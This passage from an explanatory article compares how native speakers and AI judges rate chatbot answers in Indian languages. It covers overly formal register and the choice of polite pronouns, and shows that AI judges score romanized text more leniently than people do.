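Hindi has a formal variety that takes much of its vocabulary from Sanskrit. Gemini often used it, with phrases such as *saanskritik mahatva* ("cultural importance") that would seem odd in a casual message. In all three languages, raters described Gemini's answers as too formal, and register was the fault they mentioned most often. Embedding similarity is poorly suited to detecting this because formal and casual words with the same meaning should have similar vectors.

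Register also includes politeness. *Aap kaise hain* uses the respectful word for "you", while close friends usually write *tum kaise ho*. *BaatCheet* (2026), a collection of informal Indian dialogues with translations, lists the choice of respectful pronouns among the qualities that automatic translation metrics do not fully capture.

Of the five items, naturalness contributed the most to GPT-5.5's lead over Claude (0.44 points) and register the least (0.21), although *The Invisible Gap* attributes the lead mainly to these two. The paper's commentary also calls Claude's prose the most natural-sounding, which contradicts the raters' scores.

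### AI judges on romanized text

The researchers also had Claude Opus 4.8, one of the models in the test, score the answers. It gave one of Gemini's answers 10.4 out of 12, while the native speaker gave it 3. On average, the two scores differed by about 4 points. A judge that gave every answer a 6 would have been off by only 3 points on average if the native speakers' scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 12. The average difference ignores which score was higher, so it does not show that Claude was usually too lenient.

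Gawande and Singh provide better evidence on leniency, because they had people and AI judges rate conversations in both scripts. These are the average scores for overall quality, from 1 to 5, across nine Indian languages:

| Rater | Native script | Romanized |
|---|---|---|
| Native or highly proficient speakers | 3.93 | 3.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.29 | 4.23 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.04 | 4.00 |

People rated the romanized conversations about half a point lower, while the AI judges' scores barely changed. In Kannada, people's average fell from 4.3 to 3.0, while Gemini's stayed at 4.1. With a cut-off of 4, the romanized conversations would pass only in Hindi on people's scores, but in eight languages on Gemini's and six on GPT-OSS's.

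Some of this gap may come from the instructions. Gawande and Singh told the human raters to be strict and to penalize spelling mistakes, but did not tell the AI judges to do so. Romanized text has no standard spelling, so a strict rater may also count an unfamiliar spelling as a mistake. The human raters scored only ten conversations per language and script, compared with 500 for the AI judges.

AI judges did better in *BaatCheet*. Two AI judges and expert native-speaking linguists rated 1,100 translated dialogues in Hindi, Tamil and Telugu, and the judges largely agreed with the linguists on which models were best and worst, including on naturalness and informality. The dialogues were mainly in native scripts, so the result may not extend to romanized text. The researchers also standardized the scores before comparing them, which would hide any general leniency.
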